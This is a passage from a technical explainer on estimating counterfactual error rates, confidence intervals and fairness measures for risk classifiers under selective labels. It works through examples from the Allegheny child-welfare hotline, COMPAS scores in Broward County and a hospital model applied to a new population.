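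Jin and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation*, extend this limit to a broad family of averages, including ones where the test population differs from the training population, and find that the standard correction remains optimal. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, study the partially linear model, in which the treatment adds a constant amount to the outcome. They find that double machine learning achieves the optimal rate if the random part of the treatment is Gaussian, but that better methods exist if that part is independent of the covariates and not Gaussian. Hu and Simchi-Levi list binary treatment among the cases where the standard correction is optimal, so this improvement is not available for yes-or-no decisions.

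These bounds assume that the statistician has only the fitted functions. Several 2026 papers also let the method use the learner that produced them. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (2026) examines whether this access makes it possible to improve on the product of the two functions' estimation errors. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) works out how best to use one learner that fits both functions. Its debiasing step can be applied to any initial estimates.

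Hu and Simchi-Levi settle the case of two different learners in the partially linear model. They divide each learner's error into an approximation error a, which no amount of data removes, and a stochastic error s, which comes from having a finite sample. Double machine learning has a bias of up to (a_μ + s_μ)(a_π + s_π), where the subscripts mark the outcome and treatment models. The best possible method has, up to constants,

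a_μ·a_π + min{a_π·s_μ + s_π², a_μ·s_π + s_μ²}

If both learners have only approximation error, the two expressions are equal. The best method improves on the product when the errors are stochastic and unequal. With stochastic errors of 0.3 for the outcome and 0.05 for the treatment, the product is 0.015, while the best method achieves 0.05² = 0.0025. At 10,000 cases, the first bias is larger than the standard error and the second is well below it. The theorem is about a constant treatment effect, so it doesn't provide a better estimate of E[Y⁰], but it suggests that the product can sometimes be improved on when one function is much harder to learn than the other.

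Even without access to the learner, an estimator with the best worst-case rate can be improved in particular populations. *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (2026) shows this for the integral of a squared density. Its improved estimator subtracts the part of the bias that a set of k simple functions can detect. This adds variance of order k/n², which is negligible if k is small compared with n. Removing any part of the bias helps in that problem because the bias is a squared error. The bias in estimating E[Y⁰] is a product of two different errors that may have opposite signs in different parts of the population, so removing only some of it can leave a larger total.

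## Computing confidence intervals step by step

If the evaluator fits both nuisance functions on separate folds and their errors shrink fast enough, the doubly robust estimate behaves in large samples like an average of n independent terms. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those terms divided by √n. For E[Y⁰], the terms are the values of φ. An error rate is a ratio of two averages, so the evaluator first has to calculate how much each case contributes to the error in the estimated ratio.

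### The procedure

1. Set aside test cases that the developers did not use to train the classifier, tune it or choose its cut-off. If the classifier came from elsewhere, Boyer and colleagues note, the evaluator can skip this split and test on every local record.
2. Fix the baseline decision, the outcome, the cut-off and any groups to compare before looking at the results.
3. Divide the test cases at random into K folds, with all cases from one family in the same fold. Mishler and colleagues use five folds on their recidivism data.
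4. For each fold, fit π̂ on all cases in the other folds and μ̂₀ on the T = 0 cases there. Include the classifier's output among the covariates of both.
5. Use those functions to compute φ̂ for every case in the held-out fold.
6. Pool the φ̂ values from all folds and compute the metric, for example Σ Ŷφ̂ / Σ φ̂ for the TPR.
7. Compute each case's influence value, using the formulas below.
8. Divide the standard deviation of the influence values by √n to get the standard error.
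9. Report the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors as the 95% interval.

If one family contributes several cases, their errors tend to be correlated. The evaluator then adds up the influence values within each family before step 8, squares the family totals, sums the squares, and divides the square root of that sum by n. If each call were counted twice, once for each of two siblings with identical records, skipping this adjustment would make the standard error too small by a factor of √2.

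### Influence values for error rates

Write N̂ for the average of Ŷφ and M̂ for the average of φ, so that the estimated TPR is N̂/M̂. Its error is

N̂/M̂ − TPR = (N̂ − TPR·M̂)/M̂ = (1/M̂) · (1/n) Σ (Ŷᵢ − TPR)φᵢ

This is exact. The average on the right is already close to zero, so replacing M̂ with its limit E[φ] changes the result only by a product of two small errors. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. What remains is a plain average, and its terms are the influence values. The same steps work for the other measures:

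- E[Y⁰]: φ − E[φ]
- TPR: (Ŷ − TPR)φ / E[φ]
- FPR: (Ŷ − FPR)(1 − φ) / E[1 − φ]
- Precision: Ŷ(φ − precision) / P(Ŷ = 1)

In practice, the evaluator replaces the expectations with sample averages. The influence values for each measure then sum to exactly zero, so checking this sum is a quick test of the code.

If every Y⁰ were observed, the influence value for the TPR would be (Ŷ − TPR)Y⁰/E[Y⁰]. The formula with φ replaces Y⁰ with φ, which works because the expression is linear in the outcome. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) uses this property for the TPR, the FPR and the AUC.

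Computing an interval for the numerator alone and dividing it by the estimated denominator gives the wrong interval. In the hotline example, it would give the TPR a standard error of 0.076 instead of the correct 0.022. A sample with unusually many re-referrals among flagged calls has both a large numerator and a large denominator, so most of the error cancels in the ratio.

### Intervals for the 1,000 calls

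Suppose the evaluator has the right nuisance functions for the hotline data. These are the influence values for the TPR of 0.871, with the number of calls in brackets:

| Group | Investigated | Screened out, no re-referral | Screened out, re-referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not flagged) | −0.28 (80) | 0.07 (288) | −3.44 (32) |
| 2 (flagged) | 0.12 (150) | −0.12 (105) | 0.71 (45) |
| 3 (flagged) | 0.25 (240) | −1.00 (24) | 1.08 (36) |

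The 32 re-referrals that the classifier missed account for 77% of the sum of squares. The width of the interval therefore depends mostly on how many misses the records contain. An evaluator who has seen only three or four misses has little basis for estimating the TPR, no matter how many calls the records include.

The squares add up to 494, so the variance is 0.494, the standard deviation 0.703 and the standard error 0.703/√1,000 = 0.022. For E[Y⁰], the average of φ² is 0.670, so the variance of φ is 0.670 − 0.31² = 0.574. All four measures follow in the same way:

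| Measure | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Standard error if every Y⁰ were seen | Equivalent number of fully observed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y⁰] | 0.31 | 0.024 | 0.263 to 0.357 | 0.0146 | 373 |
| TPR | 0.871 | 0.022 | 0.827 to 0.915 | 0.0190 | 733 |
| FPR | 0.478 | 0.024 | 0.432 to 0.525 | 0.0190 | 638 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.037 | 0.377 to 0.523 | 0.0203 | 297 |

The last column is the effective sample size. For E[Y⁰] it is 1,000 × 0.214/0.574 = 373, where 0.214 = 0.31 × 0.69 is the variance of Y⁰. Workers left 530 calls uninvestigated, but these give an estimate only as precise as 373 randomly chosen calls would, because 60 screened-out calls represent all 300 in group 3. Those 60 calls produce 63% of the variance of φ.

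The loss is much smaller for the TPR, whose uncertainty comes mainly from group 1, which workers mostly screened out. The loss is largest for precision because it depends only on flagged calls, and workers investigated most of those. The same records can therefore give a fairly narrow interval for one measure and a wide one for another.

An agency can also use the standard deviations to work out how many calls to include. An interval of ±0.02 would need about 4,750 calls for the TPR and about 13,300 for precision, if the new calls had the same mix.

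### The in-bin formula for precision and calibration

Coston and colleagues give an interval for the average of φ in a score bin. They take the variance of φ among the n_r cases in the bin and compute

± z √(var(φ_r)/n_r)

with z = 1.96. The influence values for precision lead to the same formula. Let n_f be the number of flagged cases, so P(Ŷ = 1) is estimated by n_f/n. The squared standard error is the average squared influence value divided by n:

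(1/n²) Σ Ŷ(φ − precision)² / (n_f/n)² = Σ Ŷ(φ − precision)² / n_f²

The sum is n_f times the variance of φ among flagged cases, so the variance of the precision estimate is var(φ | Ŷ = 1)/n_f. Replacing Ŷ with an indicator for a score bin turns precision into the bin's calibration and gives the formula of Coston and colleagues. In the example, the variance of φ among the 600 flagged calls is 0.8325, so the standard error is √(0.8325/600) = 0.037, as in the table.

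For group 3 alone, the variance is 1.2, so the standard error is √(1.2/300) = 0.063 and the interval for the rate of 0.6 runs from 0.476 to 0.724. This standard error equals that of a simple proportion among 60 calls, √(0.6 × 0.4/60). Within a single type of call, the doubly robust method cannot give a more precise estimate than the screened-out calls alone.

### The effect of the outcome model on the width

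A good outcome model makes the interval narrower. Plain IPW with known propensities gives a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.024 for E[Y⁰], and 0.0241 instead of 0.0222 for the TPR. If the outcome model predicts 0.2 for everyone, the doubly robust TPR has a standard error of 0.0232.

Zou and colleagues limit the damage from poor predictions using prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a small set of labelled cases with a model's predictions for many unlabelled ones. Their estimator starts with the TPR computed from the weighted labelled cases and adds ω times a correction. The correction is the TPR computed from predictions on all cases minus the TPR computed from predictions on the weighted labelled cases. The evaluator estimates the ω that minimises the variance, so in large samples the result is at least as precise as the estimate from the weighted labelled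 cases alone.

With the constant prediction of 0.2, the best ω in the hotline example is 0.55, and the standard error of the TPR falls to 0.0223, almost the lowest possible. Zou and colleagues prove that their estimator reaches the efficiency limit only if the predictions equal the true conditional mean, which they call unrealistic. They recommend the estimator for convenience, because it works with any existing prediction model. Their guarantee requires the probability of seeing a label to be known by design or to follow a correct parametric model. Neither condition is certain to hold on the hotline, so an evaluator would lose the protection of a second nuisance model to get a simpler calculation.

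### Comparing two classifiers or two groups

Two classifiers tested on the same calls share much of their error, so the evaluator should subtract one classifier's influence value from the other's for each case and take the standard deviation of the differences, rather than combine two separate standard errors. Mishler and colleagues prove that this works for the change in weighted error between an original classifier and an adjusted version of it.

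Suppose the agency considers a stricter rule that flags only group 3. Its TPR is 180/310 = 0.581, 0.290 lower than the current rule's. The paired standard error of the difference is 0.035, so the confidence interval is 0.290 ± 0.069. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.045 and a margin of ± 0.089.

The same method gives a confidence interval for the difference in squared error between the calibrated scores and the model that predicts 0.2 for everyone, which were compared earlier. The difference is 0.171 − 0.226 = −0.055, with a margin of 0.030. A thousand calls are therefore enough to show that the calibrated scores are better, although the other model did better on the recorded outcomes.

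Published tables often leave out the paired interval. Boyer and colleagues used data from a long-running American cohort study to compare two models of the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins. The doubly robust estimates of squared error were 0.090 and 0.087, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.005. Because both estimates come from the same people, these figures are not enough to judge whether the gap of 0.003 is real. The comparison also needed an interval for the difference.

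Groups of people are simpler because no case belongs to two of them. For a group a, the influence value of the FPR is

1{A = a}(Ŷ − FPRₐ)(1 − φ) / E[1{A = a}(1 − φ)]

It is zero for everyone outside the group. The variance of the difference between two groups is therefore the sum of their variances.

In the example with two districts, the FPR was 0.455 in the north and 0.500 in the south, with standard errors of 0.037 and 0.031, so the difference is 0.045 ± 0.094. An evaluator with 500 calls from each district could not conclude that the rates differ, even though they do. The margin would shrink to the size of the gap at about 4,300 calls in total, where a test would still detect the gap only about half the time.

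### Cut-offs chosen on the test data

The influence-value calculation assumes that the classifier is fixed. If the evaluator tries many cut-offs or models on the test cases and reports the best, its estimated performance will be too favourable on average, because chance errors help determine which one is chosen. Suppose 20 candidates have the same true performance and independent errors. The winner will look better than it is by 1.9 standard errors on average, and its nominal 95% interval will cover the truth about 60% of the time. Real candidates usually have correlated errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

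Mishler and colleagues face this problem because their method uses data to choose the probability of flipping each prediction. They therefore estimate the resulting classifier's performance on a second, independent sample, and fit the nuisance functions on separate folds within each sample.

A cut-off that flags a fixed share of cases, such as the riskiest 25%, is a gentler version of the problem. Here the evaluator isn't searching for a good result, but the cut-off still moves from sample to sample. If q is the share to flag and m is the rate of bad outcomes under the baseline decision among cases right at the cut-off, the influence value for the TPR becomes

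[(Ŷ − TPR)φ − m(Ŷ − q)] / E[φ]

The extra term arises because a sample with too many high scores raises the cut-off and drops cases whose bad-outcome rate is m. The evaluator would have to estimate m, so it is easier to fix the cut-off using the training data and keep the formula unchanged.

### AUC and whole curves

The AUC is an average over pairs, but it also has an influence value for each single case. Let G(ŝ) be the share of good-outcome cases that score below ŝ, and B(ŝ) the share of bad-outcome cases that score above it, with ties counting as half. The influence value is

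φ(G(ŝ) − AUC)/E[φ] + (1 − φ)(B(ŝ) − AUC)/E[1 − φ]

The evaluator estimates G and B with weights 1 − φ and φ. In the hotline example, the estimated AUC is 0.759 with a standard error of 0.026, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.759 ± 0.051.

A curve needs more than a separate interval at each point. With three calibration bins, each with its own 95% interval, the chance that all three cover the truth is 0.95³, or 86%. With ten bins it is 60%. To get a band that covers the whole curve 95% of the time, the evaluator can replace 1.96 with a larger number found by simulation:

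1. Give every case a random multiplier from a standard normal distribution.
2. At each point on the curve, sum the products of multiplier and influence value and divide the total by n times the standard error at that point.
3. Record the largest absolute value along the curve.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

For three independent bins, the critical value for 95% simultaneous coverage is about 2.39. A curve with many points needs a larger value. *Doubly Robust Uniform Confidence Band for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect Function* (2016) builds a band for the effect of a treatment as a function of a covariate, and its simulated 95% bands used a critical value of about 2.75. In one set of simulations, the band covered the whole curve 93.9% of the time when both nuisance models were correct, 92.6% when only the outcome model was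 correct, 88.1% when only the propensity model was correct, and 29.9% when both were wrong. Coverage is likely to behave similarly for a ROC or calibration curve, which uses the same φ-type correction, but those simulations did not test one.

### Repeated splits and the bootstrap

Different random folds give slightly different estimates, even with the same records and code. Mishler and colleagues saw this variation in their recidivism results. The usual remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with several random splits and report the median estimate. To get the standard error, the evaluator squares the difference between each split's estimate and the median estimate, adds the result to that split's squared standard error, and takes the square root of the median of these sums. If five splits gave TPRs of 0.86, 0.87, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.90, each with a standard error of 0.022, the evaluator would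 report a TPR of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.024.

Within each split, pooling φ̂ over the folds and computing one ratio is better than averaging the ratios from each fold, because a noisy denominator biases a ratio. In a fold of 200 hotline calls, the denominator of the TPR has a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of nearly 11.

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling the cases with replacement and repeating the calculation. Boyer and colleagues used 1,000 resamples. An evaluator can keep φ̂ fixed and resample only the values already computed for each case, which reproduces the influence-value standard error but takes more computation. Refitting the nuisance functions in every resample also captures their uncertainty, which matters when a parametric model for one of them is wrong. With five folds and two functions, 1,000 resamples require 10,000 fits. Because a resample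 can contain several copies of the same case, the evaluator has to put all copies in one fold so that the learners don't train on cases they later score.

Zou and colleagues prefer a variance formula to the bootstrap that an earlier method needed, partly because the formula is faster. Ulichney and Coston prove that influence values give valid intervals for the average loss on a new population, but in their experiments they use the bootstrap for every method to keep the comparison consistent. They warn that bootstrap intervals may be inaccurate for the competing estimators, which may not behave like averages in large samples. Resampling cannot correct an estimate whose bias is as large as its standard error, because every resample has the same bias.

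### Intervals that leave the range from 0 to 1

With 100 hotline calls instead of 1,000, the standard error of the TPR would be 0.070 and the interval would run from 0.733 to 1.009. A TPR cannot exceed 1. Mishler and colleagues avoid such intervals by working on the logit scale, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The delta method divides the standard error by p(1 − p), and the evaluator transforms the end points back:

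logit(0.871) ± 1.96 × 0.070/(0.871 × 0.129) = 1.91 ± 1.23

Converted back from the logit scale, the interval is 0.664 to 0.958. For a difference between two rates, which can range from −1 to 1, Mishler and colleagues apply the logit to (difference + 1)/2. With 1,000 calls the transformation has little effect, shifting the interval from 0.827–0.915 to 0.821–0.909. They also computed intervals without it and found no substantial difference.

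The logit transformation fails if the estimate itself is outside the range 0 to 1. For example, the FPR of −0.25 for the group of 20 calls has no logit because it is negative. Any interval from so few cases would mean little, so it is sensible to report that the group is too small.

### Errors in the published formulas

The theorem in Mishler and colleagues' paper gives the right general result, but several of the formulas printed around it conflict with the derivation above. An evaluator who copies those formulas will get wrong intervals.

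Their 95% interval for the weighted error is the estimate ± 1.96 · var/√n, and they say that the other measures have analogous intervals. The formula should use the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the hotline example, the TPR's influence values have a variance of 0.494 and a standard deviation of 0.703, so the printed formula gives ± 0.031 instead of ± 0.044 and covers the truth about 83% of the time. For precision, the influence values have a standard deviation above 1, so the same mistake makes the interval too wide, at ± 0.086 instead of ± 0.073.

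Another slip concerns the false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. Leaving out a factor that equals 1 for an unadjusted classifier S, the printed influence function for group a is

1{A = a}φ(S − FNR₀) / E[1{A = a}φ]

where FNR₀ is the rate for group 0. The FNR is the average of 1 − S among cases with Y⁰ = 1, so the bracket should be (1 − S − FNRₐ), with the rate of the group in question. Without the correction the influence values do not average zero. For the hotline classifier, whose FNR is 0.129, they average 0.742, and the standard error comes out at 0.066 instead of 0.022. The 95% interval for the FNR would then run from about 0 to 0.258, when the right one is 0.085 to 0.173. The proof in their appendix does start from 1 − S, so the mistake seems to be in the statement and not in the theory.

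The formulas for the estimated versions also have an inverse in the denominator, which tells the reader to multiply by the average of φ where the derivation divides by it. For the TPR or FNR in the example, that would shrink the standard error to about a tenth of its proper size. Finally, the main text gives the FNR of an adjusted classifier as

(1 − θ₀)FNR + θ₁(1 − FNR)

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the chances that the adjusted classifier flags a case that the original left unflagged or flagged. The last θ₁ should be 1 − θ₁. For a classifier that nobody has adjusted, θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, and the printed formula returns an FNR of 1 whatever the data. The version in the appendix is correct.

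The published results may still be correct, since the code may use the right expressions. But the zero-average check is worth running on any implementation.

### Do the intervals cover the truth?

In the coverage simulation by Mishler and colleagues, the classifier was a random forest whose predictions they flipped with fixed probabilities. A risk score already influenced the simulated decisions, and 30% of cases were in group 1. For each sample size, the table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true value:

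| Measure | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 98 | 92 | 87 | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| Change in weighted error | 100 | 99 | 93 | 94 | 71 | 78 |
| FPR, group 0 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| FPR, group 1 | 90 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 57 |
| FNR, group 0 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 92 | 93 |
| FNR, group 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 71 |
| FPR difference | 98 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 92 |
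| FNR difference | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 94 |

If true coverage were 95%, measured coverage over 500 runs at each sample size would fall between about 93% and 97%. Many entries at small sample sizes are above that range, so those intervals were wider than necessary. The low entries at 5,000 and 20,000 are too far below it to be due to chance.

The weighted error is the oddest row because its coverage settles at 84% or 85%. A bias of about one standard error at every sample size would explain this. In their other simulations, however, Mishler and colleagues made the nuisance errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which would make the bias negligible relative to the standard error. Intervals that are always 28% too narrow would give the same coverage, and the printed formula, which uses a variance in place of a standard deviation, would produce them if the standard deviation were about 0.72.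 The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The printed formula is very unlikely to have produced the whole table, though, because it would also give the wrong coverage for most of the other measures.

The sharp drop in coverage for group 1 at 20,000 cases fits the slowly shrinking bias described earlier. Yet the interval for the difference between the groups' FPRs still covers the truth 92% of the time at that size. Group 0 probably has a much larger standard error, which makes the interval for the difference wide enough to usually cover the truth despite the bias in group 1. An audit that reported only the difference would have missed the problem in group 1.

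## What the method showed on child welfare, recidivism and hospital data

Researchers have used simulated cases, where they know every Y⁰, to test whether the corrected error rates lead to a better judgement of the classifier than the shortcuts would. They have also applied the method to child-welfare calls, Florida arrest records and intensive-care patients, where some values of Y⁰ are unknown.

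### Simulated cases with every Y⁰ known

Coston and colleagues generated 100,000 cases. Each has one risk factor Z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a group A that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With σ for the logistic function, the rest follows from three formulas:

P(Y⁰ = 1) = σ(Z − 0.5)

P(Y¹ = 1) = 0.1 × σ(Z − 0.5)

P(T = 1) = σ(Z − 0.5 + 1.6A)

Treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 90% in both groups. The simulated decision-makers treat riskier cases more often and favour group 1, treating 71% of its cases and 40% of group 0's. The rate of bad outcomes would be 0.40 if no one were treated, and is 0.17 in the records.

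The researchers compared two logistic regression risk models, a conventional one trained on all recorded outcomes and a counterfactual one trained on the T = 0 cases. The counterfactual model performed better when evaluated on the true outcomes, but the conventional model appeared better on the recorded ones. Curves drawn from the T = 0 cases alone were inaccurate because they left out the treated population. The doubly robust curves were closest to the true ones and gave the correct ranking of the models.

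Under the formulas, a case with Z = 0 in either group has a 38% chance of a bad outcome without treatment. The recorded rate for these cases is 25% in group 0 and 12% in group 1, because group 1 gets more treatment. The conventional model is trained on these records, so it scores group 1 lower at the same underlying risk. Those lower scores improve its measured performance when it is evaluated against the same records.

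Coston and colleagues repeated the exercise with weaker and stronger favouritism, and with a treatment that only halves the risk. The doubly robust evaluation stayed closest to the truth each time. With that treatment, the two models' ROC curves were much closer together, but the counterfactual model was still better calibrated.

The simulation was an easy test for the method because logistic regression has the right form for both nuisance functions. Plug-in and IPW estimates would also have converged to the truth, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation measures the benefit of adjusting for past decisions but does not test the method's protection against a wrong model, which Bang and Robins had already examined in simulations.

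### Three verdicts on the Allegheny hotline

The same researchers then trained both kinds of model to predict re-referral, using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. The features included the allegations, the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, and county records on criminal justice, behavioural health and earlier child-welfare contact. Each evaluation method gave a different answer about which model was better:

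| Evaluated on | Better at ranking calls | Conventional model's scores | Counterfactual model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | Conventional | Well calibrated | Too high |
| T = 0 cases only | Neither | Similar to the other model's | Similar to the other model's |
| All cases, doubly robust | Counterfactual | Too low | Well calibrated |

A county that followed standard practice would have deployed the conventional model or seen no reason to prefer either. Recorded outcomes also made the counterfactual model look poorly calibrated across racial groups, because workers investigated Black families more often and the investigations lowered those families' recorded re-referral rate. The doubly robust curves showed that it was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the conventional model's scores were too low for both.

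The true counterfactual outcomes for these calls are unknown, so nobody can check directly which verdict is right. Coston and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in what happened later to the families that workers investigated. Social workers decide in turn whether to investigate a family, whether to offer services and whether to place a child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, a good risk model should give the highest scores to the placed cases and the lowest to the screened-out calls. The counterfactual model did this, but the conventional model rated a larger share of the screened-out calls as high-risk than of any other group.

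The researchers also tested how well each model, although trained to predict re-referral, could pick out the cases that ended in placement or services. An AUC of 0.50 is what random scores would achieve:

| Later decision | Conventional model's AUC | Counterfactual model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 (0.46–0.49) | 0.62 (0.61–0.63) |
| Services accepted | 0.40 (0.39–0.41) | 0.63 (0.61–0.67) |

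If the county used either model to choose half of all calls for investigation, roughly its current rate, the counterfactual model would catch 73% of the placed cases. The conventional model would catch just over 50%, about the same as choosing calls at random.

The conventional model falls below chance because it predicts re-referral under current practice, which differs from the outcome used to evaluate it here. Families who receive effective services are re-referred less often, so low scores for them are accurate under current practice. But those scores are a poor guide for deciding whom to investigate, and the indirect checks support the doubly robust ranking of the two models for that purpose.

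These checks offer much less support for the calibration results. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% rate of re-referral. The doubly robust calibration curve is also the part of the evaluation most vulnerable to error, because the paper's formulas use the counterfactual model being evaluated as the outcome model. The checks also treat workers' judgement as the standard, but both models included the workers' ratings as features, so some of the agreement between the counterfactual model and later decisions may come from those ratings.

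Overlap is another weakness. Mishler and colleagues, who used the same data a year later, estimated that about 20% of calls had a propensity above 0.99 of being screened in. If such a call was screened out, its weight would exceed 100. They dropped these calls and reported that keeping them made no substantial difference to later results. Error rates estimated without them describe only the other 80% of calls, which probably exclude many of the most alarming ones.

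### Equal observed error rates can hide unequal counterfactual ones

Many fairness methods adjust a classifier until some error rate is equal across groups, and they usually measure that rate against recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues worked out when this would also equalise the counterfactual rate. The simplest case is the rate of bad outcomes. Consistency gives, for any group a,

P(Y⁰ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) + E[T(Y⁰ − Y¹) | A = a]

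The last term is the share of the group's cases in which the past decision prevented a bad outcome, minus the share in which it caused one. If the observed rates are equal across groups, the counterfactual rates are equal only when this difference is the same in every group. This condition is a rearrangement of the one in the paper's first theorem.

The two districts in the hotline example do not meet the condition. Their recorded re-referral rates are equal, but investigations prevented 92 re-referrals in the north and 62 in the south.

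For precision, the same equation applies among the flagged cases. The condition for equal true and false positive rates is more complicated. The independence assumptions that would guarantee it include equal rates of bad outcomes across groups, both observed and counterfactual. Coston and colleagues think such conditions will rarely hold in child welfare or criminal justice, where research suggests that people of some races are more likely than others at the same risk to receive an intervention. Even random assignment would not be enough. In their hypothetical example, a school assigns a tutor at random, but the tutor helps only boys.

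To see how much damage an adjustment could do, the researchers took the counterfactual model from their simulation and applied a standard method that equalises observed error rates. These rates are "generalised", meaning they use the score ŝ instead of a yes-or-no label. The generalised false negative rate (FNR) is the average of 1 − ŝ among cases with a bad outcome, and the generalised false positive rate (FPR) is the average of ŝ among the other cases.

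| Measure | Group 1 before | Group 0 before | Group 1 after | Group 0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, recorded outcomes | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| FNR, counterfactual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| FPR, recorded outcomes | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| FPR, counterfactual | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment removed an observed gap of 0.02 but created a counterfactual gap of 0.06. It raised the counterfactual FNR for both groups, and more for group 0, which already received less treatment. Since treatment helps in this simulation, the supposedly fairer model would have added to that group's existing disadvantage. A second method, which reweights the training data until both groups have the same observed rate of bad outcomes, also made the counterfactual rates unequal when they had been equal before.

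The size of the effect depends on how well treatment works. When treatment removed 70% of the risk instead of 90%, the same adjustment left counterfactual FNRs of 0.64 and 0.65, a gap too small to matter much. Coston and colleagues did not run the experiment on the hotline data because the two racial groups there already had similar base rates and error rates. The result shows that the harm can occur, but the paper does not show it occurring in a real system.

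### COMPAS scores in Broward County

Mishler and colleagues tried their adjustment on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The adjustment flips labels to even out the counterfactual error rates. They used scores and public arrest records from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 to 2016, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. After filtering, the data covered 5,278 people, 3,175 recorded as African-American and 2,103 as Caucasian. Scores of 5 to 10 count as high risk, and the outcome is reoffending within two years.

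The baseline decision is release before trial, but the data do not record who was released. The researchers therefore set T = 0 for anyone who left jail within three days of arrest, which gave 3,645 released and 1,633 detained. They used random forests for both nuisance functions and estimated the error rates on a held-out half of the data:

| Counterfactual rate | African-American | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
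| FPR, original scores | 0.43 (0.36–0.49) | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) |
| FNR, original scores | 0.30 (0.25–0.35) | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) |
| FPR, adjusted scores | 0.39 (0.33–0.45) | 0.42 (0.37–0.47) |
| FNR, adjusted scores | 0.36 (0.31–0.40) | 0.41 (0.35–0.46) |

By this estimate, COMPAS gave a high-risk label to 43% of the African-American defendants who would not have reoffended if released and to 24% of such Caucasian defendants, and the intervals for the two rates are far apart. ProPublica's analysis of recorded outcomes had found gaps in the same directions, so the counterfactual evaluation agreed with that analysis.

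The definition of release may help explain why. Someone who left jail on the fourth day counts as detained, as does someone held for months. The first person probably spent most of the two years free, so their recorded outcome is likely close to Y⁰. Mishler and colleagues call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary", noting that Florida generally requires a bail hearing within 48 hours but that raising bail money can take longer.

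Exchangeability is the larger worry, because a judge at a bail hearing knows much more about a defendant than the covariates cover. The covariates were gender, three age bands, the number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, race and the COMPAS label. The researchers present the analysis as an illustration of the method and write that they "resist drawing strong substantive conclusions about COMPAS".

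The adjustment flipped 9% of the labels and raised the total error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. The gap in false positive rates closed mainly because the rate for Caucasian defendants rose from 0.24 to 0.42. The rate for African-American defendants fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. An agency that cares about the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk might not consider this an improvement.

Two rows of the published table seem to have their labels swapped. The table gives the difference in FPR between the groups as −0.24 and the difference in FNR as 0.18, but the group rates imply differences of 0.19 and −0.23. The same swap appears in the results for the adjusted scores.

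On the Allegheny calls, Mishler and colleagues found little disparity to correct. They trained a model on the T = 0 cases and flagged the riskiest 25%. The groups' counterfactual FPRs differed by 0.02 ± 0.01 and their FNRs by 0.09 ± 0.08. They also found a limit of the adjustment. The method returned a classifier that flagged almost nobody when a false alarm counted more than 1.5 times as much as a miss, and one that flagged everyone when a miss counted more than twice as much as a false alarm.

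The worked example behaves in the same way. The classifier makes 330 false alarms and 40 misses, while flagging nobody makes 310 misses and flagging everyone makes 690 false alarms. Flagging nobody has the lowest weighted error if a miss counts less than 1.2 times as much as a false alarm, and flagging everyone does if a miss counts more than nine times as much. Both extremes fully satisfy the error-rate standard of fairness, so a method that uses only the label and the group will choose one of them when the two kinds of error are weighted unequally enough.

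### A new hospital with no labels of its own

Selective labels are only half the problem when a hospital buys a risk model that developers built elsewhere, because its patients also differ from those in the old records. Ulichney and Coston estimate the average loss L that a fixed model would have in the new population, with no outcomes from that population at all. Their estimate is

(1/n_new) × [ Σ ĥ(X) over new cases + Σ (ĝ(X)/ê(X))·(L − ĥ(X)) over labelled old cases ]

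Here ĥ is the loss model, fitted to the labelled old cases, and n_new is the number of new cases. ĝ(X) is the estimated probability that a case with covariates X comes from the new population, and ê(X) is the probability that it is an old case with a label.

Suppose a second county wants to know how often the hotline classifier would be wrong about Y⁰ there. It has 1,000 calls with no outcomes: 200 of type 1, 300 of type 2 and 500 of type 3. The classifier's error rates for the three types are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so its true overall error rate is 0.43. Suppose also that the loss model predicts 0.304 for every call, the average error among the first county's 530 screened-out calls, so that only the correction can bring the estimate to 0.43.

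| Correction | Weights on types 1, 2 and 3 | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.304 |
| Missing labels only | 1.25, 2, 5 | 0.370 |
| Different population only | 0.5, 1, 1.67 | 0.340 |
| Both | 0.625, 2, 8.33 | 0.430 |

Correcting only the labels estimates the classifier's performance in the wrong county, even with a perfect loss model. Correcting only the population would work with a perfect loss model, because the method averages the model's predictions over the new calls. If the loss model is poor, the method's weights are too small to correct the model's errors.

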